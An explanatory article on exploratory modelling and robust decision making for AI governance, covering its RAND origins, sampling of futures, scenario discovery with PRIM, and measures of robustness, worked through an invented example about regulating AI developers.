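# Exploratory modelling for AI governance: using computer simulation to test policies across many possible futures

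## What exploratory modelling is and why it is proposed for AI policy

Exploratory modelling uses computer simulation to compare policies when nobody can confidently predict the future. Analysts run a model many times under varied assumptions to learn how their conclusions depend on those assumptions, not to produce a forecast. The approach grew out of military analysis at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in the 1980s and early 1990s, and planners later used it for water supply, energy and coastal protection. Since about 2022, a few writers have argued that it also suits the governance of artificial intelligence (AI).

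Exploratory modelling is proposed because lawmakers already have to write rules for advanced AI while experts are far apart on how fast the technology will advance and how dangerous it will be. The rules have to specify what developers must test, who needs a licence and perhaps how much computing power one project may use, and which rules are sensible depends on both the speed and the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. Some leaders of frontier laboratories expect artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, within one to four years. Part of the gap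 exists because the two groups are not forecasting quite the same thing. But the paper also notes that people with the same training, employer and data still often disagree widely about both the timing and the danger.

Even with a good forecast, policymakers would not know what effect each rule would have. If someone puts the chance of a disaster at 20 percent, a minister still does not know whether a licensing rule would lower that chance or only move the dangerous project abroad.

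### Predict, then act

Planners usually settle on a forecast and then pick the policy that does best under it, an approach critics call "predict, then act". Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, find this pattern in most government preparation for AI: officials rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those with the highest expected harm. This works well when the forecast is reliable. When it isn't, planners can get stuck trying to agree on a forecast, or they can agree on one and choose a policy that may do badly if that forecast is wrong.

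Policymaking stalls when the parties must agree on the assumptions before they discuss the policy, because anyone who dislikes the policy can delay it by casting doubt on the assumptions. A duty to report serious AI incidents might be worthwhile whether human-level AI is two years away or twenty, but a legislature that is still arguing about the date will not find that out. Mengesha and colleagues see a similar problem in plans that delay action until a threshold is crossed, such as a new model having a dangerous capability. Governments can disagree about where the threshold lies or whether a system has crossed it, and this could paralyse them, as similar disagreements have paralysed climate negotiations.

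When the parties do agree, they may rely too heavily on what they agreed. An influenza pandemic was the top risk on the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues judge that this made the response to COVID-19 ineffective. They add that the UK's risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. A planner might expect the more unusual dangers of advanced AI to fall into these groups. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise concludes that robust public governance cannot depend on a single forecast of progress through 2030. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, in which RAND sets out its alternative approach, goes further. Its criticisms of predict-then-act include hubris among experts and distrust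 among the public.

### Deep uncertainty

Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to results, how likely the possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. Standard decision analysis needs all of these. It scores an action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(o(a, s))

The sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*. Here o(a, s) is the outcome that the action produces in that state, p(s) is the probability of the state, and u measures how good the outcome is. In AI policy, every term is in dispute. Nobody has a tested account of how laboratories would respond to a licensing regime, so *o* is uncertain. Estimates of p(s) vary as widely as the timelines above. A company, a security ministry and a civil liberties group will not weigh growth, safety and freedom in the same way, so each would use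 a different *u*.

Max Reddel's *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an article that grew out of a 2022 talk, uses a five-level scale of uncertainty from the decision literature. Level 1 is near-certainty. At level 2 the analyst knows the probabilities of the alternative futures, and at level 3 can only rank them by likelihood. Deep uncertainty begins at level 4, where the analyst can list plausible futures but not rank them. Level 5 covers futures that nobody has thought of. Reddel argues that expected-utility reasoning is useless when probabilities are unavailable. Many decision theorists would answer that a careful person can always assign some probability to a belief. This dispute matters most for choosing among policies.

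Some aspects of AI are less uncertain than level 4, though. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and capital investment are useful for prediction. An analyst can give such quantities a narrow range and keep wide ranges for factors such as the behaviour of rival governments.

### Models that predict and models that explore

The underlying distinction comes from Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher who was working on a US Army project about the value of intelligence and electronic warfare in combat. He set it out at length in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) and brought it to a wider readership in a journal article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993).

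Bankes argued that large computer models kept disappointing the people who commissioned them for policy work because policy analysts mostly cannot check their predictions against experiment. Some critics blamed the size of the models and others the software, but engineers had successfully simulated wind tunnels and nuclear explosions with enormous programs in old languages such as FORTRAN. Those engineers could test their predictions. In policy work, the experiment may be impossible, the historical data thin or the theory immature, and in a nonlinear system a small error in the inputs can produce a large one in the results. For example, analysts cannot stage a third world war several times to test a combat model, or run the 2030s both with and without a cap on computing power.

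If no experiment can single out the correct model, adding detail to make a model look realistic improves only its appearance. But analysts also need not settle on one model. They can run many versions and look for conclusions that hold across all of them. Each run is what Bankes called a "computational experiment", which yields information about the model by showing what would follow if its assumptions held. Sensitivity analysis, the check on how much the outputs change when the inputs do, is a routine final step in most predictive studies but the main result of an exploratory one.

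Later practitioners call one complete set of values for the uncertain assumptions a *future*. They call the whole collection of runs, each pairing one policy with one future, an *ensemble*.

Simulation runs can support a decision without predicting anything. One way is through an *a fortiori* argument. Suppose a critic says that a duty to report AI incidents would cost more than it is worth. The analyst sets every disputed assumption in the critic's favour, with high compliance costs, rare incidents and slow progress. If the duty still does better than having no duty, the two sides can stop arguing about the true values, at least for this choice and as far as they accept the rest of the model. A single run can also count against a popular policy by showing a plausible future in which it fails.

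Bankes described the computer in this role as "a prosthesis for the imagination". He cautioned that no study can examine every plausible model, so people must use their judgement to decide where to look, and that the analyst must establish outside the model whether its insights apply to the world. He compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through a complicated argument but doesn't make the argument more convincing. He also warned that modellers describe in detail whatever they know how to model and leave out the rest. This warning applies directly to AI, where spending on chips is much easier to put into an equation than the behaviour of a frightened government.

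### From combat simulations to water planning

In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set sail for the South Atlantic. RAND had invested heavily in computer simulations of combat, and colleagues who distrusted them challenged the modellers to predict the war. They thought this was a fair test, because everyone knew which forces each side had and the two-month voyage left ample time for the analysis. The modellers declined, saying that their models were meant to give insight. The sceptics asked how insight could be worth anything if it came from models whose predictions nobody could trust. Exploratory modelling is, in effect, a reply to them, made about ten years later. It treats a model as useful if it can help an admiral decide which ships to send, even if it can't predict the battle.

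The first uses were military. Bennett, Bankes and Brooks (1997) applied the approach to choosing a mix of weapons. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes turned it into a general method for long-term policy, which RAND now calls robust decision making (RDM). An RDM study tests candidate policies over many futures, finds where they fail and revises them. The aim is to find policies that perform well against the alternatives across a wide range of futures, rather than the policy that is best in one. The method favours policies that can change as events unfold, and it leaves the final weighing to people.

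Water managers were among the main users in the years that followed, and RAND also lists energy and coastal resilience among its current applications. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) reviewed how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has drawn on decision making under deep uncertainty, the wider family of methods that includes exploratory modelling. It is harder to establish whether these studies led to better decisions than to show that they were carried out.

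### The case for using it on AI

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, has since made a broader case for this family of methods. He argues that some transformation of society is now inevitable after seventy-five years of rapid growth in human activity, and that expert predictions often undermine trust in such a period because experts are sure to be surprised along with everyone else. He recommends that experts use several models, expect to learn as they go, and work out robust policies with the people affected. He thinks this could repair communication between experts, officials and the public. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, Lempert (2025) counts disruptive new technologies among the products of that growth and says that experts should help find policies with good outcomes "no matter what the future brings".

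That phrase overstates what the method can do. A study can show only that a policy holds up across the futures someone put into it, and a surprise is likely to fall outside them. The point about trust is more modest and more plausible, but it is a hope about how people will react, expressed by one of the method's founders.

Reddel made the case for AI specifically in *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series for AI governance researchers. Companies, regulators, users and states react to one another, so the effect of a rule depends on a chain of responses. He therefore prefers agent-based models, which simulate many separate actors that follow rules and affect one another, to standard economic models, which assume markets in balance and actors with perfect foresight. The standard models cannot represent the panic that a sudden leap in AI capability might cause. The actors also want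 different things, so Reddel would measure growth, safety and equality separately and show the trade-offs among them, whereas a conventional study would combine them into one score. The pace of the technology is also deeply uncertain, and policies need to work even if expectations about it are wrong. For these reasons, AI governance looks like the kind of problem for which RAND built these tools.

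The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a model of AI development good enough to be worth running ten thousand times. Reddel sketched two models, one about fairness across demographic groups and one about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and presented both as very rough.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026), a proposal posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in June, suggests two ways to bring computational exploratory modelling to AI governance. Dawn Drescher had seen many AI forecasts and illustrative scenarios, but no such modelling in the field. The cheaper option is an open-source base model that think tanks could adapt to their own questions. The more ambitious option is a consultancy that would adapt the model for each client, down to details such as which officials to approach, and with which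 proposal, if China lays siege to Taiwan.

Drescher's main argument is that traditional scenario planning prepares for a few written futures, and there are too many possible combinations of events to cover that way. In the Taiwan example, Drescher lists three forms the attack might take and four possible outcomes for the island's chip factories. The US government may or may not have taken each of three measures: building up domestic production, stockpiling chips and offering residence to Taiwanese engineers. The Dutch government, whose country makes the key chipmaking machines, may or may not agree to export controls. Together these give 3 × 4 × 2³ × 2 = 192 combinations, before considering who is ahead in AI or willing to negotiate.

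The count alone does not show that written scenarios are inadequate. Many of the 192 may call for the same response, in which case a few well-chosen stories would be enough, and Drescher calls the point an assumption worth testing. A computer also only combines the factors that someone has listed. Drescher's motivating example is the founding of OpenAI, which completely surprised people who had been debating how to confine an AI. A model they had built beforehand would have contained that future only if one of them had thought to include a company that would not try to confine its AI. The proposal also lists other risks: think tanks that share a base model may all fail in the same way, AI companies could use the public version to anticipate their critics, and think tanks may lack the time to take part.

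Mengesha and colleagues applied the principles of RDM on a smaller scale, without a simulation. They built a grid of crisis scenarios from opposed pairs of conditions, such as intended and unintended harm, and rated the capabilities a government would need in each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every decision rule they tried. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before settling how likely each crisis is. So far it is based on only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice by the research team itself, and the team calls the ranking tentative.

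There are other ways to respond to the same uncertainty. Forecasters try to reduce it by combining expert surveys, prediction markets and trends in computing power into probabilities that planners can use. Scenario writers describe a few futures in enough detail for officials to think each one through, as the UK government did for five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Advocates of general resilience look for measures that would help on almost any view of the future. For example, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding overregulation of AI in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act later.

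## How an exploratory study is run, step by step

An exploratory study starts with a decision somebody has to make and a few policies they might adopt. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis "backward", because it begins with a plan and then looks for assumptions under which the plan would fail.

One of their cases is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California. Its 2005 plan for the next 25 years took no account of climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it again. A real model like theirs has too many parts to follow by hand, so the arithmetic is easier to see in an invented example about AI regulation, with only two uncertainties and arbitrary numbers.

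### Framing the problem

The people with a stake in the decision first have to agree on what they are deciding. RAND analysts usually record this in a table called XLRM, after its four parts:

- exogenous uncertainties (X), which affect the result but lie outside the decision-maker's control
- policy levers (L), which the decision-maker can set
- relationships (R), meaning the model that works out what follows from a given set of uncertainties and levers
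- outcome measures (M), the results that people care about.

In the invented example, a government is choosing among three ways of regulating AI developers. It doesn't know how far AI capability would grow if nobody restrained it, or how much progress safety research will make.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Capability growth *g* and safety progress *s*, each from 0 to 10 |
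| L: levers | Light rules, a fixed cap or adaptive rules |
| R: relationships | Capability reached, *c*, equals *g* under light rules. The fixed cap holds *c* to at most 4. Adaptive rules hold *c* to at most *s* + 1. |
| M: outcome measure | Value = *c* − 3 × (any excess of *c* over *s*), minus a running cost of 1 for adaptive rules |

In this model, each unit of capability adds one unit of value, but each unit beyond what safety can handle does three units of harm. Suppose growth is 8 and safety progress is 3. Under light rules, capability reaches 8, which is 5 more than safety can handle, so the value is 8 − 15 = −7. The cap stops capability at 4, which is only 1 more than safety can handle, so the value is 4 − 3 = 1. Adaptive rules also stop it at 4, but their running cost reduces the value to 0. The table gives the results for this future and three others.

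| Future (*g*, *s*) | Light rules | Fixed cap | Adaptive rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 9): fast growth, strong safety | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| (8, 3): fast growth, weak safety | −7 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 5): slow growth, adequate safety | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| (3, 1): slow growth, very weak safety | −3 | −3 | −2 |

No policy is best in every row. Light rules do well whenever safety keeps pace. The cap halves the benefit in the first future but avoids a loss in the second.

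The contents of an XLRM table depend on who is making the decision. An American export control on AI chips is a lever for officials in Washington but an uncertainty for a regulator in London, so the two would need different tables even if they used the same model. This is one reason RAND held workshops with the water agency's managers and constituents.

### Choosing ranges and sampling futures

For each uncertainty, the analysts choose the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. Testing a range can reveal that a conclusion depends on a particular assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The cost to taxpayers depended on whether a future Congress would compensate property owners who had no insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that it would pay them nothing,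 and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert's team let the compensation vary from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses. They report that at almost any level above zero the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion.

The next step is to pick specific futures from within the ranges. A full grid, which tries every combination of values, is practical only for a few uncertainties, because the number of futures multiplies with each one added. Two uncertainties with ten values each make 100 futures, but fifteen with only five values each make 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. At one second per run, testing a single policy in all of them would take more than 900 years.

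Most analysts instead use Latin hypercube sampling, described in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 2000, a reprint of their 1979 paper). To draw 1,000 futures, the analyst divides the range of each uncertainty into 1,000 intervals of equal probability and takes one value from each. The computer then matches the values of the different uncertainties at random, so that each future gets one value for each uncertainty. Every uncertainty is therefore sampled across its whole range, however many others there are. This helps when only a few of the inputs turn out to matter and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

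McKay and his co-authors tested the method on a reactor-safety research model that simulates a burst water pipe. They drew samples of 16 runs and repeated this 50 times. The estimate of average pressure varied about a quarter as much from sample to sample as it did with simple random sampling. They also proved that the method does at least as well as random sampling if the output moves in only one direction as each input rises.

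Models of AI policy may not meet that condition, and the invented example meets it only in part. The condition holds when the outcome is whether light rules fail, because more growth can only bring failure closer and more safety progress can only delay it. It does not hold when the outcome is the value of light rules, which rises with *g* until *g* passes *s* and then falls. Latin hypercube sampling also spreads the sample along each range separately, so it can still miss a rare combination of several extreme values.

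McKay and his co-authors assumed that the analyst knew the probability of each input value. Under deep uncertainty nobody knows these probabilities, so analysts usually sample evenly across each range, as *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) describes. Even sampling explores the whole of each range, but it doesn't mean that all the futures are equally likely. A policy that fails in 30 percent of the runs therefore doesn't necessarily have a 30 percent chance of failing.

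### Running every policy in every future

The analyst tests every policy on the same set of futures, so that no policy looks better just because it was tested on easier ones. Most agent-based models also involve chance, so the analyst has to repeat each pairing of policy and future several times. Three policies, 1,000 futures and 20 repeats make 60,000 runs, which would take one processor about six weeks at a minute per run.

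Analysts seldom write the software for this themselves. The most widely used package is probably the Exploratory Modelling and Analysis (EMA) Workbench, a Python library from Delft University of Technology. According to its project page, it designs the experiments, runs them on one machine or a cluster, and helps analyse the results. The user supplies the model by connecting one built in another program, such as Excel, Vensim (for system dynamics) or NetLogo (for agent-based models). The Workbench's *Alternative packages* page lists several other open-source options, including Rhodium for Python and OpenMORDM for the statistical language R.

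The result is a large table with one row for each run. Someone then has to define failure. The water agency counted a future as a failure if its plan's cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. By that standard, the 2005 plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures.

In the invented example, let a policy fail when its value drops below zero. Light rules can fail only when *g* is larger than *s*, and then their value is

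*g* − 3(*g* − *s*) = 3*s* − 2*g*

This is negative when *g* is more than 1.5 times *s*. On a square plot with *g* along the bottom and *s* up the side, the failures fill a triangle in the lower right with an area of 33.3 out of 100, so light rules fail in one third of the evenly sampled futures.

### Finding the conditions for failure

The triangle is easy to see on a plot of two uncertainties, but with fifteen the analyst needs an algorithm to describe where the failures are. This step is called scenario discovery. Groves and Lempert (2007) proposed it in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* as a way to derive scenarios from model runs. Planners traditionally write scenarios before any analysis, whereas scenario discovery produces them afterwards, and each one describes a group of futures in which a particular policy fails.

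The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It searches for a "box", a set of simple limits on a few inputs, such as "*g* above 5 and *s* below 5". PRIM starts with a box that holds all the runs. It tests cutting a thin slice, perhaps a tenth of the runs, from the top or bottom of each input's range, and removes whichever slice leaves the highest failure rate among the remaining runs. It then repeats this with each smaller box, and is called "patient" because each cut removes so little.

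In the invented example, the first slice could come from any of the four sides of the square. The strip where *s* is above 9 contains no failures, because a failure there would need *g* above 13.5. PRIM removes that strip, and the failure rate rises from 33 to 37 percent. The next three slices also come from the top of the safety range. By then the upper limit on *s* is about 6.6, and another slice there would remove more failures than one from the bottom of the growth range, so PRIM switches to that side. After thirteen slices, the box contains the futures with *g* above 4.1 and *s* below 4.3.

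This peeling produces a series of boxes, each inside the one before. A second stage, called pasting, widens a box again where PRIM has cut too far. The user then chooses one box from the series. The user can remove the runs in that box and start again on the rest to look for a second group of failures, as the Uncertain Futures guide to the method explains.

To choose a box, the user compares two scores:

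coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of the box in which the policy fails. People who work in machine learning know them as recall and precision. The analyst in the invented example might round PRIM's limits to "*g* above 5, *s* below 5", which is easier to remember. That box has an area of 25. Light rules succeed only in a corner with an area of about 2.1, where *g* is barely above 5 and *s* is nearly 5. They fail in the other 22.9, so the density is 22.9 ÷ 25, or about 92 percent. The total area of failure is 33.3, so the coverage is 22.9 ÷ 33.3, or about 69 percent. Rounding makes little difference, since PRIM's own box has a density of 93 percent and a coverage of 71 percent.

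Raising one score usually lowers the other:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| *s* below 6.67 | 100% | 50% |
| *g* above 5, *s* below 5 | 69% | 92% |
| *g* above 7.5, *s* below 5 | 38% | 100% |

The middle row is a good summary, but it leaves out nearly a third of the failures. Most people would choose it and call it "fast growth, slow safety". In one of the failures it omits, the future (3, 1), growth is slow, but light rules still lose 3 because safety research has made almost no progress. A minister who remembered only the scenario's name might think that slow growth made light rules safe.

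### Scenario discovery on real data

The EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* runs PRIM on data that Bryant and Lempert used in a 2010 article. The data come from 882 runs of a model of energy from biomass with nine uncertain inputs, and 89 of the runs are cases of interest. The densest box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest. Six conditions define the box, which leaves out the other 44 cases of interest.

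The tutorial therefore goes back to a looser box with four conditions. A statistical test suggests that one of them, the cost of cellulosic fuel, could be there by chance, so the user drops it. The remaining three are a limited amount of biomass, a high price for the fallback fuel and demand that responds weakly to price. This box contains 95 runs, 68 of them cases of interest, for a coverage of 76 percent and a density of 72 percent. PRIM finds no acceptable second box, so 21 cases go unexplained. The software produced a series of boxes, and the user chose this one partly because three conditions are easier to explain than six.

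That preference also helps explain why analysts like PRIM. The main alternative, classification and regression trees (CART), keeps splitting the inputs in two until it has sorted all the runs into groups. On the biomass data, it produces eight boxes and spreads the 89 cases across five of them. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often scores higher than PRIM on coverage and density, but that it tends to need too many regions to be useful in policy work.

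How simple a description has to be is a matter of taste. In the most recent comparison of these algorithms, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) note that researchers don't agree on what makes a result interpretable, though most judge it by the number of conditions. They repeat old advice to use no more than three or four regions, each defined by two or three uncertainties.

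A box also fits many failure regions poorly because its sides run parallel to the axes, while the boundary of the failures is often slanted or curved. In the invented example, the true boundary is the slanted line *g* = 1.5*s*, which a box can only approximate. The rule "growth is more than one and a half times safety progress" would be exact, and some algorithms search for slanted boundaries like this one. With more inputs, though, their rules become weighted sums of quantities such as economic growth, fuel prices and investment risk, which are hard to explain. When ter Horst and colleagues tested one such algorithm against PRIM and CART, it did no better overall.

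A more serious problem is that PRIM can be unreliable when there are few runs. It estimates the failure rate in each slice from the runs that fall there. If the true rate is μ and the slice contains *n* runs, the variance of the estimate is μ(1 − μ)/*n*. With 200 runs and slices that each contain a tenth of the remaining runs, the first slice contains 20. If its true failure rate is 20 percent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so PRIM can easily fail to distinguish it from a slice where the rate is 30 percent. After ten cuts, a slice contains only about seven runs. Arzamasov and Böhm found that boxes from small samples are largely random.

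Their remedy is to train a second, statistical model on the runs, use it to predict the results of many more, and give those predictions to PRIM. On average this cut the number of simulation runs needed by 75 percent. It should be useful to anyone with a slow model of AI development, although the statistical model can misrepresent how the simulation behaves. A simpler check is to repeat the analysis on random subsets of the runs. In the biomass tutorial, the three retained conditions appeared in all ten repetitions.

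### Revising the policies

Once the analysts know where a policy fails, they can try to repair it. For the water agency, three of the six uncertainties explained most of the high-cost results. Costs were high when rainfall declined by at least 10 percent, noticeably less of it soaked into the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more severely than expected. If any one of these conditions was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

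RAND then tested a version with the same first steps, in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. The number of futures with high costs fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose a version that also expanded water recycling and the storage of surplus water in wet years. This version had high costs in 25 futures. Another option would have avoided high costs in almost every future, but it was the hardest to carry out. The team ranked the options by difficulty because it had no better data on their cost.

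The same loop can be applied to the invented example. Across the whole square, the fixed cap fails in 21 percent of futures and adaptive rules fail in 34 percent, slightly more than light rules. But adaptive rules never lose more than 3, while light rules can lose 20. The measure used to compare policies determines whether frequent failures or large ones count as worse.

Adaptive rules fail for two reasons. Some failures occur when *g* is below 1, because there is too little capability to offset the running cost. Most occur when *s* is below 3, because the rules let capability exceed safety by one unit, which does 3 units of harm, more than a small amount of capability can offset. This suggests a stricter version that holds *c* to at most *s*. It fails only if *g* or *s* is below 1, which happens in 19 percent of the square, and it never loses more than 1. It does at least as well as the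 original adaptive rules in every future.

That looks like a clear improvement, but the model assumes that the government can measure safety progress exactly and act on it immediately. In a second round, an analyst should add measurement error to the uncertainties and test the stricter rule again. The original one-unit margin might then do better or worse, depending on the size and direction of the errors.

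An analyst can also use optimisation to search for the future in which the new policy performs worst, as the EMA Workbench's *Open exploration* tutorial points out. Most studies sample futures evenly and use optimisation to look for good policies. Searching for the worst future is a useful check on a policy that has passed every test so far, because an even sample can miss a small region where the policy does very badly.

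### Searching for policies with several objectives

So far, people have proposed the policies. When the levers have many possible settings, a computer can search for good combinations, but someone first has to define what counts as good. The invented example combines the objectives into one score, in which a unit of excess capability is three times as bad as a unit of capability is good. The parties may never agree on that ratio. The alternative is to keep the objectives separate and search for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those where any change that improves one objective worsens another.

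Take the level of the fixed cap as the lever, and aim for high capability and little excess over safety. The averages across the square are:

| Policy | Average capability | Average excess over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Cap of 4 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Cap of 6 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| No cap (light rules) | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Adaptive rules | 3.8 | 0.5 |

None of the first four policies beats another on both objectives, so the choice among them depends on how much risk people will accept for more capability. Adaptive rules beat the cap of 4 on both, but they cost 1 to run, so they no longer beat it on every objective if running cost is added as a third. Leaving out an objective can therefore hide a policy's drawbacks.

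For larger problems, analysts usually use evolutionary algorithms. The computer starts with random policies and tests each one over a set of futures. It keeps those that no other policy beats on every objective, combines and alters them to produce new ones, and repeats the process for many generations. The result is a collection of policies with different trade-offs, and people still have to choose among them.

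A search that tests 100 policies per generation in 100 futures, over 200 generations, requires two million simulation runs. Analysts therefore often search with only a few futures, chosen because existing policies do badly in them, and then test the best policies on a much larger sample. The second test is important because a policy tuned to a few bad futures may do poorly in the others.

### The choices that remain with people

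An analyst's opinions shape the results before the computer runs the model, and the choice of ranges is the simplest example. If the analyst in the invented example let safety progress go up to 20 instead of 10, light rules would fail in one sixth of the futures instead of one third, even though neither the policy nor the world had changed. Someone who favours light rules could get the lower figure just by being more optimistic about what is plausible, so readers learn very little from the share of failures unless the report also gives the ranges.

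The outcome measure matters as much. Suppose a security ministry thinks a unit of excess capability is ten times as bad as a unit of capability is good, while a company thinks it is 1.5 times as bad. Using the same model and futures, the ministry would find that light rules fail 45 percent of the time, while the company would find that they fail 17 percent of the time. An analyst can run both versions and show each side the other's result. This may help them see what they disagree about, though it won't settle who is right.

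Choosing which policies to test is also a judgement. The first round couldn't show that a stricter adaptive rule was available, because nobody had included one. The framing also rules out some policies altogether, because the invented example treats safety progress as an uncertainty, which the government can't affect. A real government could pay for safety research or require companies to do so, and that might be the best policy. To test this, someone would have to move part of *s* from the uncertainties to the levers.

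The most important choice is the model itself, because the thousands of futures in a study like this are all variations on one model. In every future of the invented example, developers obey the cap, and faster capability growth has no effect on safety research. If either assumption is wrong, drawing more pairs of *g* and *s* won't reveal it.

Analysts can reduce this problem by running rival models side by side. *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, a conference paper, recommends simulating sets of alternative models when experts disagree about how a system works. In the invented example, a second model might have developers move abroad as soon as the cap starts to limit them, so capability reaches *g* anyway. The cap would then do no better than light rules in any future, and the choice between the two models would matter more than the values of *g* and *s*.

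## How to choose a robust policy, and the case for using probabilities instead

The simulations produce a result for every policy in every future, and someone must then use those results to choose a policy. A robust policy performs well across the futures, but there are several measures of robustness, and the best policy can depend on which one is used. Some of the best-known measures date from around 1950 and need no probabilities. Many decision theorists consider this a defect, because they think a government should estimate the probabilities as well as it can and act on them.

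### Four ways to score a policy

Let v(a, f) be the value of policy *a* in future *f*. The most cautious measure is a policy's worst result:

worst case(a) = min over f of v(a, f)

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the policy with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. In the invented example about regulating AI developers, light rules lose 7 in their worst future, the fixed cap loses 3 and adaptive rules lose 2, so adaptive rules are the maximin choice. Maximin depends only on each policy's worst outcome, so adaptive rules would remain the choice even if light rules were worth 8,000 instead of 8 in the future with fast growth and strong safety.

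Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested looking at regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a future than the best available policy would have done there:

largest regret(a) = max over f of [max over b of v(b, f) − v(a, f)]

Here *b* runs over all the policies on offer. In the future (8, 3), where the cap is best with a value of 1, light rules score −7, which gives them their largest regret, 8. The cap's largest regret is 4, because it gives up half the benefit in (8, 9), and adaptive rules never have a regret above 1. Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, therefore also picks adaptive rules. This rule suits people who expect others to judge them in hindsight. It also does not count against a policy any loss that no policy on the list could have avoided. In the future (3, 1) adaptive rules lose 2, but their regret is zero because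 the other two policies lose 3.

A third approach sets a target *t* and counts the futures in which the policy meets it:

share meeting target(a) = (number of futures with v(a, f) ≥ t) ÷ (number of futures)

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who observed that people often look for a good enough option instead of the best one, which he called satisficing. With a target of 1, the cap succeeds in three futures out of four and the other policies in two. But the result depends on the target. With a target of 0, adaptive rules succeed as often as the cap, and with a target of −2 they succeed in every future. With a target of 5, the cap never succeeds.

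The last measure is expected value, which weights each result by the probability of the future:

expected value(a) = Σ p(f) · v(a, f)

If the four futures are equally likely, adaptive rules rank first. But if a minister is 80 percent confident in (8, 9), the future with fast growth and strong safety, and spreads the remaining 20 percent evenly over the other three, light rules rank slightly ahead.

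| Measure | Light rules | Fixed cap | Adaptive rules | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −7 | −3 | −2 | Adaptive |
| Largest regret | 8 | 4 | 1 | Adaptive |
| Futures with value of at least 1 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Cap |
| Expected value, equal odds | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | Adaptive |
| Expected value, 80% on (8, 9) | 5.93 | 3.27 | 5.60 | Light |

So each of the three policies is best by some respectable measure, even though everyone is using the same model and the same futures.

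### When the measures disagree

If one policy does better than another in every future, none of these measures can rank it lower. The measures can disagree when each policy does better in some futures. Water planners have done most of the empirical research on how often this matters in practice.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared ten measures on three cases: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for a hypothetical Dutch river. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both put two plans in the same order. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 98 percent of pairs when the Lake Como policies were judged on flooding, but on only 46 percent in Adelaide. The Adelaide figure was low because many of the plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, so maximin ranked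 them as equal. A model of AI risk would have the same problem if it included a future in which every policy ends in catastrophe.

Other pairs of measures agreed much more. Minimax regret and the simple average across futures ranked at least 89 percent of pairs of options in the same order in every comparison, so the choice between those two measures would seldom have mattered much in these cases. The comparison of rankings did not include the share of futures meeting a target, the measure that disagrees with the others in the invented example.

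*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) tested target-based measures on water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. It found that the choice of method, including the definition of robustness, led to substantially different plans. It recommends a target with several parts, which the people affected help to set. Reed and Herman's slides, *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (2016), give an example from a similar regional water problem, where the utilities wanted reliability above 99 percent, water restrictions in fewer than 20 percent of years and worst-case costs below 5 percent. Of the robustness measures compared, only the target with several parts selected a plan that met all three requirements. This result supports using such a target, although a measure built around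 people's requirements is more likely to do well when the test is whether those requirements are met.

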